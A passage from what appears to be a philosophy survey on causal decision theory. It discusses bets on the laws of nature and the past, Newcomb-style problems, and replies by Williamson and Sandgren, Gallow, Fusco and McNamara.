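They reply that Betting on Laws* isn't a genuine decision because it violates act-state independence. They state this requirement using counterfactuals, with the slogan "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference."

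There are four candidate hypotheses in Betting on Laws*:

| | If she were to endorse L | If she were to deny L |
|---|---|---|
| Right either way | win | win |
| Right only by denying | lose | win |
| Right only by endorsing | win | lose |
| Wrong either way | lose | lose |

Suppose that L is true and she endorses it. On the small-miracle account, she would also have been right if she had denied it, so the hypothesis in the top row, that she would be right either way, is true. In the world where she does deny L, a law has been broken and L is false. It needn't be true there that she would have been right to endorse L, so the top-row hypothesis can be false. Because whether she would be right either way depends on what she chooses, these hypotheses cannot serve as the states of a decision problem. L and its negation cannot serve as states for the same reason.

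Most versions of CDT do not state this requirement explicitly. Williamson and Sandgren think that is because dependency hypotheses meet it automatically in ordinary cases, as Lewis assumed they would. They reject a weaker requirement on which the states only have to be *causally* independent of the choice. They already use counterfactuals to say how outcomes depend on acts, and they see no reason to treat the dependence of states on acts differently. Under the weaker requirement, L and its negation would seem to pass, since she has no causal influence on them, and CDT would recommend endorsing L.

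Ahmed could try to rescue his counterexample by arguing that if the bet can refer to the actual world, so can the hypotheses. The claim that she would in actual fact be right either way does not vary with her choice, so the four hypotheses would pass the test and CDT would again give the wrong result. Williamson and Sandgren answer that "dependency hypothesis" is a technical term, which causalists can define as they like, and that they define it without reference to the actual world. They also ask why anyone would insist on that reference in the hypotheses while forbidding it in the bet. But their own solution allows it in the bet and forbids it in the hypotheses, and the main argument for this is that it gives the right result.

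If Betting on Laws* is not a decision, CDT makes no recommendation about it. This may seem inadequate, because the physicist seems to have a clear reason to endorse L. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this intuition comes from confusing a bet on L with a bet on L@. She should endorse L@, and we hardly ever need to distinguish that from endorsing L. A bet on L that is *not* about the actual world is more like a bet on what the laws would be if she acted differently. Williamson and Sandgren have no strong intuition that a rational person should be able to make such a bet.

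This reply is less convincing because the two bets always pay the same. Whatever she writes, she will be paid in the actual world, where L and L@ are either both true or both false. So whether she endorses or denies L, she gets the same payment under either description. The descriptions differ only about what she would have received had she done something else. It is hard to believe that she faces a real decision under one description and none under the other when no one could find the difference in a contract or bank account.

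A causalist might find it reassuring that, since the payments are the same, anyone offered Betting on Laws* can treat it as a bet on L@ and follow CDT's advice about that. But if she is entitled to do this, the small-miracle account was wrong about what is at stake in her choice, and rewording the bet only hides the mistake. The impossible-worlds approach handles this better because it keeps L true in the closest worlds under either description, so both bets are genuine decisions and she should endorse L in both.

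### Gallow's causal models

Gallow reaches similar results with possible worlds alone. He evaluates counterfactuals using a *causal model*, which consists of variables, their actual values, and equations that show how some variables influence others. Suppose that someone turns down an even $1 bet on heads and the coin lands heads. Let B be 1 if she bets and 0 if she doesn't. Let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Her winnings in dollars are then

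W = B × H.

To find out what would have happened if she had bet, we set B to 1, leave alone everything that B does not influence, and work out the rest. The coin still lands heads, so she would have won $1. A counterfactual is true if its consequent comes out true in some *correct* causal model when we do this, and false if its consequent comes out false in some correct model. If no correct model includes everything the counterfactual mentions, Gallow's theory doesn't settle whether it is true or false.

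He applies the rule to an altered version of Ahmed's bet on the laws. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that miracles never happen.

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Back the laws | $10 | $0 |
| Back a miracle | $1 | $11 |

On the small-miracle account, CDT recommends backing a miracle. If the agent is going to back the laws, she will win $10, but if she had switched, there would have been a miracle and she would have won $11. If she is going to back a miracle, she will win $1, but if she had switched, she would have won nothing. So backing a miracle looks better by $1, whichever bet she expects to take.

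In Gallow's model, A is 1 if she backs the laws and 0 if she backs a miracle, and M is 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if there isn't. Her winnings are

W = 10 × A × (1 − M) + 11 × (1 − A) × M + (1 − A) × (1 − M).

Her choice does not influence M. So if M is 0, it remains 0 when we change A, and she gets $10 by backing the laws and $1 by backing a miracle. CDT therefore recommends backing the laws. Gallow treats a bet on the exact initial state of the universe the same way, replacing M with a variable for that state. CDT then recommends betting on the state she is certain the universe began in.

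Anyone can write down a model that gives the answer they want, so Gallow needs to explain what makes a model correct. Part of his explanation is that one variable influences another only if the value of the first determines the value of the second, in the way the equation describes, in all possible worlds not too different from ours. These include worlds where the agent makes her actual choice in a slightly different way.

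If nearby worlds differ from ours by small miracles, then some of those in which she backs the laws contain a miracle, while the actual world doesn't. Her choice therefore doesn't settle whether there is a miracle, and so doesn't influence it. If nearby worlds instead have slightly different pasts, then none of them contains a miracle, whatever she chooses, so again her choice has no influence. A parallel argument shows that she doesn't influence the initial state. Gallow therefore doesn't have to decide between Lewis and Dorr about which worlds are close.

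Claim 4 fails because the variables in a correct model must also be distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values be possible. Gallow defends this with an example in which someone wins if a die lands on five, the only number that is both odd and high (four or more). If a model treated "high" and "odd" as separate variables, it could imply that the die would still have landed odd if it had not landed high. That seems false, since it might have landed on two.

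No correct model contains variables for the agent's choice, whether there is a miracle, and the exact initial state all at once. One combination of their values is impossible, because if there is no miracle and the initial state is the actual one, she has to make her actual choice. One correct model implies that there would have been no miracle had she chosen differently, and another implies that the initial state would have been the same, but no correct model implies both.

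This is a more principled way to give up the inference than simply declaring it invalid, because the condition on variables is useful in ordinary cases. It also avoids contradictory outcomes, but the same condition leaves the theory without an answer about some bets.

### A bet on the past and the laws together

Suppose the agent must bet on the single proposition that the universe began in a particular exact state *and* there are no miracles. She is certain of both parts. As before, betting on the proposition wins $10 if it is true and nothing if it is false, and betting against it wins $1 if it is true and $11 if it is false.

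Gallow's theory does not determine whether this proposition would still have been true had she chosen differently, so it doesn't determine what CDT recommends. He argues that the case is still not a counterexample to CDT, because he finds it unclear which bet is better, and CDT will recommend whichever bet is better given the counterfactual that turns out to be true. He also doubts that the proposition as a whole is outside her control, even though each of its parts is outside her control.

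In support, he gives an example in which two things are each outside someone's control but their combination isn't. A person could flip a coin but doesn't. Nothing she could have done would have made it land heads, and nothing would have made it land tails. But she could have made sure it landed one way or the other by flipping it, so whether it lands on neither side is under her control.

The example refutes the principle that two things outside someone's control are always outside her control when combined, but it is less helpful for this bet. The person with the coin controls whether it lands because flipping it would *cause* it to land, whereas choosing a different bet wouldn't cause a miracle or a different beginning of the universe. The agent is also certain that the proposition is true, so she is certain that she will get $10 if she backs it and $1 if she bets against it. It seems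 clear that she should back it, as EDT recommends. If CDT does not recommend this too, Gallow's theory has only moved the original problem to a more complicated bet.

Schwarz discusses a similar bet that is harder to judge. A person has strong independent evidence for L and for P, where P says that the past and L together determine her to lower her hand. She lowers her hand to accept the conjunction of L and P, and raises it to reject it. Schwarz thinks that she should accept it. But if she raises her hand, the conjunction must be false, so she is certain to be right in rejecting it. Even EDT therefore recommends rejection. Suppose that her credence in the conjunction is 0.98 and her credence that she will lower her hand is 0.99. Then

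V(accept) = 0.98 / 0.99 ≈ 0.99

V(reject) = 1.

Schwarz takes this as a reason to stop evaluating options by imagining situations in which the agent chooses them. One could also conclude that rejection isn't so bad here, because the agent exchanges near-certainty of being right for complete certainty. Unlike the physicist who denies L, she knows that her act would guarantee that she was right.

The bet also shows how much remains unsettled about impossible worlds. The closest world in which she raises her hand keeps both L and P, but it may or may not contain the proposition that L and P are *both* true. If it does, she would be wrong to reject the bet, as Schwarz wants. But impossible worlds don't have to contain everything that follows from the propositions in them, so the answer depends on which propositions we choose to include.

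Schwarz raised a related worry about his own sketch. If L and P would both still be true and she would still raise her hand, the outcome is contradictory, and it isn't obvious how to assign it a value. If we leave out one of these facts, the outcome is incomplete and may omit something she cares about. Williamson and Sandgren answer that an impossible world gets its utility from the outcomes that hold in it, such as winning or losing. That is enough for someone who cares only about winning her bet. It is less clear how to assign utility for someone who also cares how facts about the world fit together, such as someone who values her choices following from the past, because in the impossible world the past and the laws determine her to do one thing and she does another.

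### The advice to Alice

If neither the past nor the laws would have been different, P would have had the same truth value whichever bet Alice took. Bet 1 therefore comes out $9 better than Bet 2, as it did on the small-miracle account. Allowing impossible worlds gives this result, as does reading P as a claim about the actual world. Gallow's rule seems to give it too, since P concerns only the ancient past, which Alice's choice does not influence. A causalist who thinks Alice's choice is just like Newcomb's problem will welcome the advice to take Bet 1.

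Williamson and Sandgren think that Alice should take Bet 2, and they recognise that their solutions to the bet on L remove one excuse for CDT's advice. Joyce could say that no dominance argument applied to Alice's case because its states depended on her act, but this reply fails if P stays fixed whatever she does.

They describe two more cases in which holding the past and the laws fixed leads to trouble. In one, a physicist about to bet on L learns from a friend that L, if true, determines that she will not endorse it. Her credence in L stays at 0.98. CDT with impossible worlds still gives endorsing L a score of 0.98, although she now knows that if she endorses L, it is false and she loses the bet.

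The other case is a problem specifically for bets about the actual world. Someone offers an agent a bet on whether she actually takes this very bet. Taking it costs her $10 if she actually takes it and pays $100 if she actually doesn't. Turning it down costs nothing. Clearly she should turn it down, because if she takes it, she loses $10. But suppose she thinks it only 10% likely that she will bet. If the proposition that she takes the bet is about the actual world, its truth doesn't vary with the choice she is considering, so CDT values betting at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89. On an ordinary reading, the proposition would be true if she bet and false if she didn't, and CDT would correctly value betting at −$10. Making the physicist's bet about the actual world rightly keeps its outcome from varying with her choice, but doing the same here gives the wrong answer.

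Williamson and Sandgren accept that these are counterexamples to CDT as usually formulated. They therefore combine their solutions with Selective CDT, which drops outcomes that the agent knows would break the laws. The physicist who has heard from her friend drops the outcome in which L is true and she endorses it. Endorsing L then scores 0 and denying it scores 0.02, so she should deny it. The agent who bets on her own betting similarly drops the outcome in which she wins $100, and Alice takes Bet 2.

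The combination gives good advice in all of these cases, but it requires the agent to take seriously a world in which she does something that the past and the laws may rule out when she evaluates denying L in the original bet, and to ignore such a world when she evaluates Bet 1. Williamson and Sandgren justify the difference by what the agent knows. The physicist in the original bet has no idea which choice L determines her to make, whereas Alice knows which bet P rules out.

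## Letting deliberation or context change what is held fixed

Elga's proof concerns an agent who evaluates both bets with the same credences and supposes her options in the same way each time. Under those conditions, she can't be required both to raise her hand to endorse L and to keep it down for the bonus in Newcomb on the past. But the conditions may be too strict. Fusco argues that the agent's credences change as she deliberates, and change differently in the two cases. McNamara argues that what she should hold fixed depends on the context.

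### Laws as predictors

Fusco treats laws of nature as predictors of the agent's choice. The agent is sure that some laws hold and that, given the exact early state of the world, they predict what she will do. L is her leading candidate for these laws. She is uncertain whether L is true and what it predicts about her hand. Her evidence for L is strong, but it doesn't help her work out the prediction, which would require an impossibly detailed description of the past.

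But she is sure that the true laws predict whatever she does. If she starts to expect that she will raise her hand, she becomes more confident that L predicted it and gains no new reason to doubt L.

Jeffrey conditioning is the standard rule for this kind of change. It applies when something makes a person more or less confident of a claim without making her certain. Suppose her credences in two options, A and B, change. Her new credence in any proposition X should then be

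Cr_new(X) = Cr_new(A) × Cr(X | A) + Cr_new(B) × Cr(X | B).

Her conditional credences stay the same, and only the weights change. In the worked example for Elga's proof, the agent's credence in R was 0.99 given that she raises her hand and 0.01 given that she keeps it down. If she thinks each choice equally likely, her credence in R is 0.5. If she begins to lean towards raising her hand, and her credence that she will rises to 0.8, her credence in R becomes 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794. Her credence in L is 0.98 given either choice, so it stays at 0.98.

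### How a leaning changes the advice

Changes of this kind can alter what CDT recommends. In Fusco's version of the case of the traveller fleeing from Death, she can go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago, almost certainly names the city she will choose. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying is worth 0. At first, she thinks it 60% likely that the book says Damascus, so under CDT Aleppo scores 6 and Damascus 4. But as she sets out for Aleppo, she becomes more confident that she will end up there, and therefore that the book says Aleppo. Once she is 70% confident, Aleppo scores about 3 and Damascus about 7, so CDT now recommends Damascus.

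This is called decision dependence, meaning that an option's score depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose it. It also occurs in Newcomb's problem, where a player who leans towards taking both boxes becomes less confident that the million is there. But both options' scores fall by the same amount, so taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead and is always recommended.

In Death in Damascus, each city looks worse to the agent the more she expects to go there. Fusco's reply to Elga starts from the opposite kind of case, in which each option looks better the more the agent expects to take it.

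### Two predictors in New Jersey

In two decision problems, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. In the first, a very reliable predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. In the second, a different predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever he expected.

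| | Predictor expected her to stay | Predictor expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| First problem: stay | $10 | $0 |
| First problem: go | $0 | $15 |
| Second problem: stay | $20 | $0 |
| Second problem: go | $25 | $5 |

The second problem has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Let s be her credence that she will go, and treat the predictors as certain to be right. Then in the first problem

U(stay) = 10(1 − s)

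U(go) = 15s

and in the second

U(stay) = 20(1 − s)

U(go) = 20(1 − s) + 5.

She has collected money in Hoboken every month for years, so she starts out 75% confident that she will stay. In the first problem, staying is therefore worth $7.50 and going $3.75. In the second, staying is worth $15 and going $20.

Fusco first applies an account of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed in 1990. The agent compares each option's score with the average, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to choose each option. She becomes more confident that she will take the options that score above average and less confident that she will take the others. She then updates her other credences by Jeffrey conditioning, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until nothing changes.

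She starts both problems with the same credences. In the first, the average starts at about $6.56 and staying is above it, so she becomes more confident that she will stay, and ends up certain that she will stay and collect $10. In the second, going is always above average, so she ends up certain that she will go and that there is no $20 in her account.

Fusco thinks the same can happen in Elga's two cases. The proof shows that no single set of credences can justify both causalist choices. Fusco argues that refuting CDT would require showing that nobody who *starts* with a single set of credences can end up making both choices. When the agent learns that she will be paid for being right about L, her credences may move towards raising her hand, and so towards R. When she learns about the bonus in Newcomb on the past, they may move towards keeping her hand down, and so towards R being false.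 Fusco therefore rejects the assumption that the agent uses the same credences in both cases when she supposes each option to evaluate it. She accepts Elga's other main restriction, that impossible combinations of L, R and a choice have a probability of zero even under supposition.

An agent can reasonably change her beliefs because of a prize, since the prizes are evidence about what she will do, and what she will do is evidence about the prediction. Similarly, someone who finds out that a restaurant serves her favourite cake can reasonably become more confident that she will order dessert.

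### Where deliberation starts and ends

On Skyrms's account, the result can depend on the agent's initial leaning. In the first New Jersey problem, the two options have equal scores when s is 0.4. A woman who starts with s at 0.25 stays at home and gets $10. If she had started at 0.5, going would have been worth $7.50 and staying $5, so she would have gone to Secaucus and got $15. Two people with the same options, prizes and evidence about the predictor can get different advice because one of them is used to staying at home.

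Fusco prefers a more permissive rule. An agent should choose, if possible, a *ratifiable* option, which is one that scores at least as high as every alternative when she is almost certain that she will take it. Both options are ratifiable in the first problem, so the woman may go to Secaucus whatever she expected at the start. As she becomes more confident that she will go, the average score falls to $6 before it rises to $15. The rule removes the influence of her initial leaning but doesn't determine which option she should choose, whereas EDT requires her to go.

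If she goes to Secaucus, she acts against her initial belief that the money was 75% likely to be in Hoboken, and CDT initially valued going at half as much as staying. But she doesn't act against her initial conditional credences, since she already expected $15 given that she went and only $10 given that she stayed. By the time she reaches Secaucus, she is also confident that the money is there. Her only new evidence, however, is about her own choice. A strict causalist may find this too close to choosing an option for the good news it brings, even though Fusco's rule permits the trip without requiring it.

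The bet on L is different, because Jeffrey conditioning leaves the physicist's credence in L at 0.98. If she denied L, she would be taking the 2% side of an even bet after deliberating as well as before. Changing her credences about what L predicts doesn't make this any more reasonable, so Fusco's reply succeeds only if CDT requires her to endorse L.

### Does the proof still apply?

Fusco grants for the sake of argument that the agent should endorse L, but doesn't derive this from a particular way of supposing. On the small-miracle account, CDT still gives the wrong advice. Denying L scores 0.02 more than endorsing it whatever the physicist expects to do, so under Skyrms's rule she becomes steadily more confident that she will deny it. Once she is certain of this, endorsing scores 0 and denying 0.02, so she denies L while 98% confident that she is wrong. Endorsing L isn't ratifiable either,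 because if she were almost certain that she would endorse it, endorsing would score about 0.98 and denying about 1.

Another way of supposing won't solve this, because Elga's proof applies to the credences an agent has at the end of her deliberation as well as to those she has at the start. Fusco says that in Newcomb on the past, keeping one's hand down is better *whatever* one's credences about one's own choice are, so it must be better with the credences at which the agent is meant to endorse L. Elga's proof then implies that, with those same credences, denying L scores at least as high as endorsing it. So the agent can reach credences at which endorsing L scores higher only if there are also credences at which she shouldn't take the bonus.

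This difficulty is hard to see in the New Jersey problems because they don't conflict the way Elga's cases do. The woman's initial credences already support her choice in each problem, by $7.50 to $3.75 in the first and by $20 to $15 in the second, so she can choose differently in the two problems without changing her mind about anything.

The New Jersey predictors also differ from laws. When the woman is certain that she will stay, she can still imagine going to Secaucus after the predictor wrongly expected her to stay. She is sure this won't happen, but it isn't contradictory. But if L and R are both true, she can't keep her hand down. Fusco accepts this, so she can't fill in the missing outcome here as she does for a human predictor.

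The reply works better for someone who is completely certain of L. On the small-miracle account, her two options always have equal scores, so both are ratifiable and she may endorse L. She would be certain she was right if she ended up endorsing L, and certain she was wrong if she ended up denying it. A rule of choosing the ratifiable option with the best final score would therefore require her to endorse L. But Fusco's rule allows either choice, and the original physicist isn't quite certain of L.

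Fusco argues that her approach doesn't have to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different had the agent chosen differently. In another version of the first New Jersey problem, the woman is certain that the predictor used the true deterministic laws. She can hold the prediction fixed, compare the prizes, and update her credences as she leans toward one choice or the other, without deciding what else would have been different. This works because her prizes depend only on the prediction and her choice. The bet on L, however, pays according to whether L is true, so CDT can't evaluate it without some view about whether L would have been true had the agent chosen differently.

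### Which question matters?

McNamara begins with how people ordinarily use counterfactuals. What we hold fixed seems to depend on what we are discussing. Someone who says that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons may be right in a conversation about modern armies, while someone who says he would have used catapults may be right in a conversation about ancient ones.

He also considers a person who declines a bet on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air. The coin lands heads. It seems true that if she had accepted, she would have won. We hold the result fixed even though the coin landed after she made her choice, because her choice didn't influence it. But it doesn't seem true that she would have won if someone had flipped a different coin, because that would have been a different causal process. McNamara concludes that the relevant question is how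 the coin landed, and that we may hold the answer fixed only when the imagined change has no causal influence on it.

He turns this into a rule for decisions. A suitable question divides the possibilities into answers that meet three conditions:

- every option is possible under every answer;
- the agent's choice has no causal influence on which answer is true;
- each answer, together with an option, settles what the agent gets.

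When an agent considers choosing differently, she should keep the answer to the relevant question fixed. McNamara illustrates the second condition with an example from Joyce. A man offers to "protect" a driver's parked car for $10. If she refuses, he will smash the windscreen, which would cost $100 to repair. The driver can hold fixed whether the man is a villain, but she shouldn't hold fixed whether the windscreen gets smashed and conclude that paying only wastes $10, because paying makes a difference to whether it gets smashed.

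The rule gives the right advice about L, where the relevant question is whether L is true. Both options are possible under either answer, the physicist has no causal influence on the answer, and the answer determines which option wins. With the answer held fixed, each option's score is her credence that it is right, so she should endorse L. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the player should take both boxes.

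Another of McNamara's examples involves the past and the laws together. Someone certain of determinism is offered a bet that wins her $1 if the past and the laws determine that she accepts it, and loses her $1 if they don't. Clearly she should accept. But suppose CDT held fixed whether they determine her to accept, and her credence that they do was p. Accepting would be worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If she thinks she will probably decline, this is negative, and according to CDT she should turn down a free dollar.

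McNamara's rule avoids this. The question of whether the past and the laws determine her to accept isn't suitable, because either answer rules out one of her options. That leaves only a trivial question, whose single answer covers every possibility. Accepting then wins $1 and declining wins nothing, so she should accept.

McNamara treats a harder version the same way. The agent must choose between two bets with the same payoffs as Alice's. The first wins $1 if the past and the laws determine her to take it, and loses $10 if they don't. The second is a bet on the same claim but pays $9 more either way, so it wins $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. According to McNamara, Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that various forms of CDT therefore recommend the second bet. On McNamara's theory, she should take the first, because she is certain to win $1 with it and to lose $1 with the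 second.

### When two questions compete

Alice's original bet is harder because P is about one exact state of the ancient past. McNamara assumes that Alice is almost certain of a particular system of laws, which can again be L. Under L, P determines her to take Bet 2, and not-P determines her to take Bet 1. The question of whether P is true meets the three conditions, and if she holds its answer fixed, Bet 1 is $9 better. But another way of dividing the possibilities also meets the conditions.

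| | L is true | L is false, P is true | L is false, P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

With these states, Bet 2 is better if she is confident enough of L. She can't hold the answers to both questions fixed, because P and L together rule out Bet 1. McNamara's solution is to use the most detailed question that is no more detailed than either, which here is the trivial question. Any possible world in which she makes a given choice may then count as the most similar one, so it is indeterminate what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

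McNamara assigns credences in this situation by a procedure like drawing worlds from an urn without replacement. A world's chance of being drawn depends on Alice's credence in it, and the order in which the worlds are drawn represents how similar they are to the first one. Alice's credence that she would win if she took Bet 2 is the chance that she wins in the first world drawn where she takes Bet 2. This equals her ordinary conditional credence that she wins given that she takes Bet 2. So when the relevant question is trivial, McNamara's version of CDT gives the same advice as EDT. Bet 2 is worth about $1 and Bet 1 about −$1, so Alice should take Bet 2.

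By the same reasoning, the agent in Newcomb on the past should raise her hand when the prize is large enough. McNamara's theory therefore doesn't give both verdicts Elga wanted. McNamara resists the second because he thinks the causal dominance argument works there only if we focus on whether the past was favourable, whereas in the ordinary Newcomb problem it works on every admissible reading.

This distinction is weaker than it looks. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, holding fixed whether the predictor was right would favour taking one box. McNamara rejects this question partly because holding its answer fixed seems to require *backtracking*, or imagining that the past would have been different. But Alice also has to imagine a different past if she holds L fixed and imagines taking the other bet. McNamara could answer that Alice has to imagine differences only in microscopic details, while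 the Newcomb player has to imagine different contents in a box. That difference is real, but it is the one Dorr uses to let the microscopic past vary, and it doesn't come from what is at stake in the two decisions.

It is also unclear what makes a question relevant. If every suitable question counts, context does little to determine which questions are relevant. If a question counts only when the agent has it in mind, the advice may depend on what she happens to be thinking about. Alice would take Bet 1 if she had thought only about P, but Bet 2 if she had also thought about L, even with the same credences and payoffs. It is hard to see why this difference in attention should change which bet is rational.

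### A bet with stakes on the past and the laws

Elga challenged theories of this kind to handle a choice that combines his two cases. Fusco constructs one by adding their payoffs together. The agent gets $1 million if R is true, $1,000 if she keeps her hand down, and $2,000 if she is right about L. As before, she endorses L by raising her hand and denies L by keeping it down.

| | L and R true | L true, R false | L false, R true | L and R false |
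|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $1,002,000 | impossible | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | impossible | $1,000 | $1,003,000 | $3,000 |

Suppose again that her credence in L is 0.98 whichever option she chooses, and that if L is false, R is equally likely to be true or false. What she should do then depends on what she holds fixed.

| What she holds fixed | Better option | Margin |
|---|---|---|
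| The past, with small miracles | Keep her hand down | $1,040 |
| The laws, with small changes to the past | Raise her hand | $980,920 |
| Both, with impossible worlds | Raise her hand | $920 |

A causalist who accepts both of Elga's verdicts would probably want the last result. The agent can't influence whether she gets the million, so she should ignore it. She is very likely to win the $2,000 by endorsing L, and that is worth more than the $1,000 she gives up.

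Fusco reaches a similar conclusion. She says this is a Newcomb problem only if the bonus for keeping one's hand down is bigger than the prize for being right about L, so two-boxers have no special reason to keep their hands down here. The agent may start out confident that L predicts she will keep her hand down, in which case raising it would probably bring her nothing extra and keeping it down would bring $1,000. But if she becomes confident that she will raise it, she also becomes confident that L predicted this and that she will get the $2,000. Fusco thinks the agent will then be certain that she did better than she would have by keeping her hand down.

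These figures seem to require two different ways of supposing. At the start, raising her hand brings nothing extra only if L would then be false. At the end, keeping it down would have brought just $1,000 only if L would still have been true. If L would have been false, she would have received $3,000 on top of the million and regretted raising her hand. If L would have been true but R false, she would have lost the million. To get Fusco's comparison at the end, the agent has to hold both L and R fixed, which she can't do if impossible combinations have a probability of zero.

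Joyce's 2016 view, as Fusco describes it, avoids that problem by having the agent ignore the columns in which L is true, since one of her options is impossible there. If L is false, keeping her hand down pays $3,000 more. But she would then ignore possibilities that have 98% of her credence, and she would have to keep her hand down even if the prize for being right about L were a million dollars. Fusco suggests that her own view makes a similar point in another way, namely that even if one option is impossible, the agent can choose which one she will justifiably believe is impossible. That may explain how someone can deliberate under determinism, but it doesn't settle what she would have received for the option she rejects.

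McNamara's rule does seem to give a definite verdict. A question with three possible answers meets his conditions: L is true; L is false and R is true; or L and R are both false. If she holds the answer fixed, raising her hand is worth $991,960 and keeping it down is worth $11,040. Whether R is true is no longer a suitable question by itself, because if she raises her hand, her prize also depends on L. Combining the questions about R and L doesn't work either, because some of the combined answers rule out an option.

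So his theory can handle at least this mixed bet, and it recommends raising her hand. But it does so mainly because raising her hand is good evidence that R is true. Suppose the prize for being right about L is only $1 and the bonus for keeping her hand down is $900,000. Raising her hand is still worth about $990,000 and keeping it down about $910,000. McNamara's rule therefore recommends that she give up $900,000, almost entirely for a prize that depends on the state of the world in 1900.
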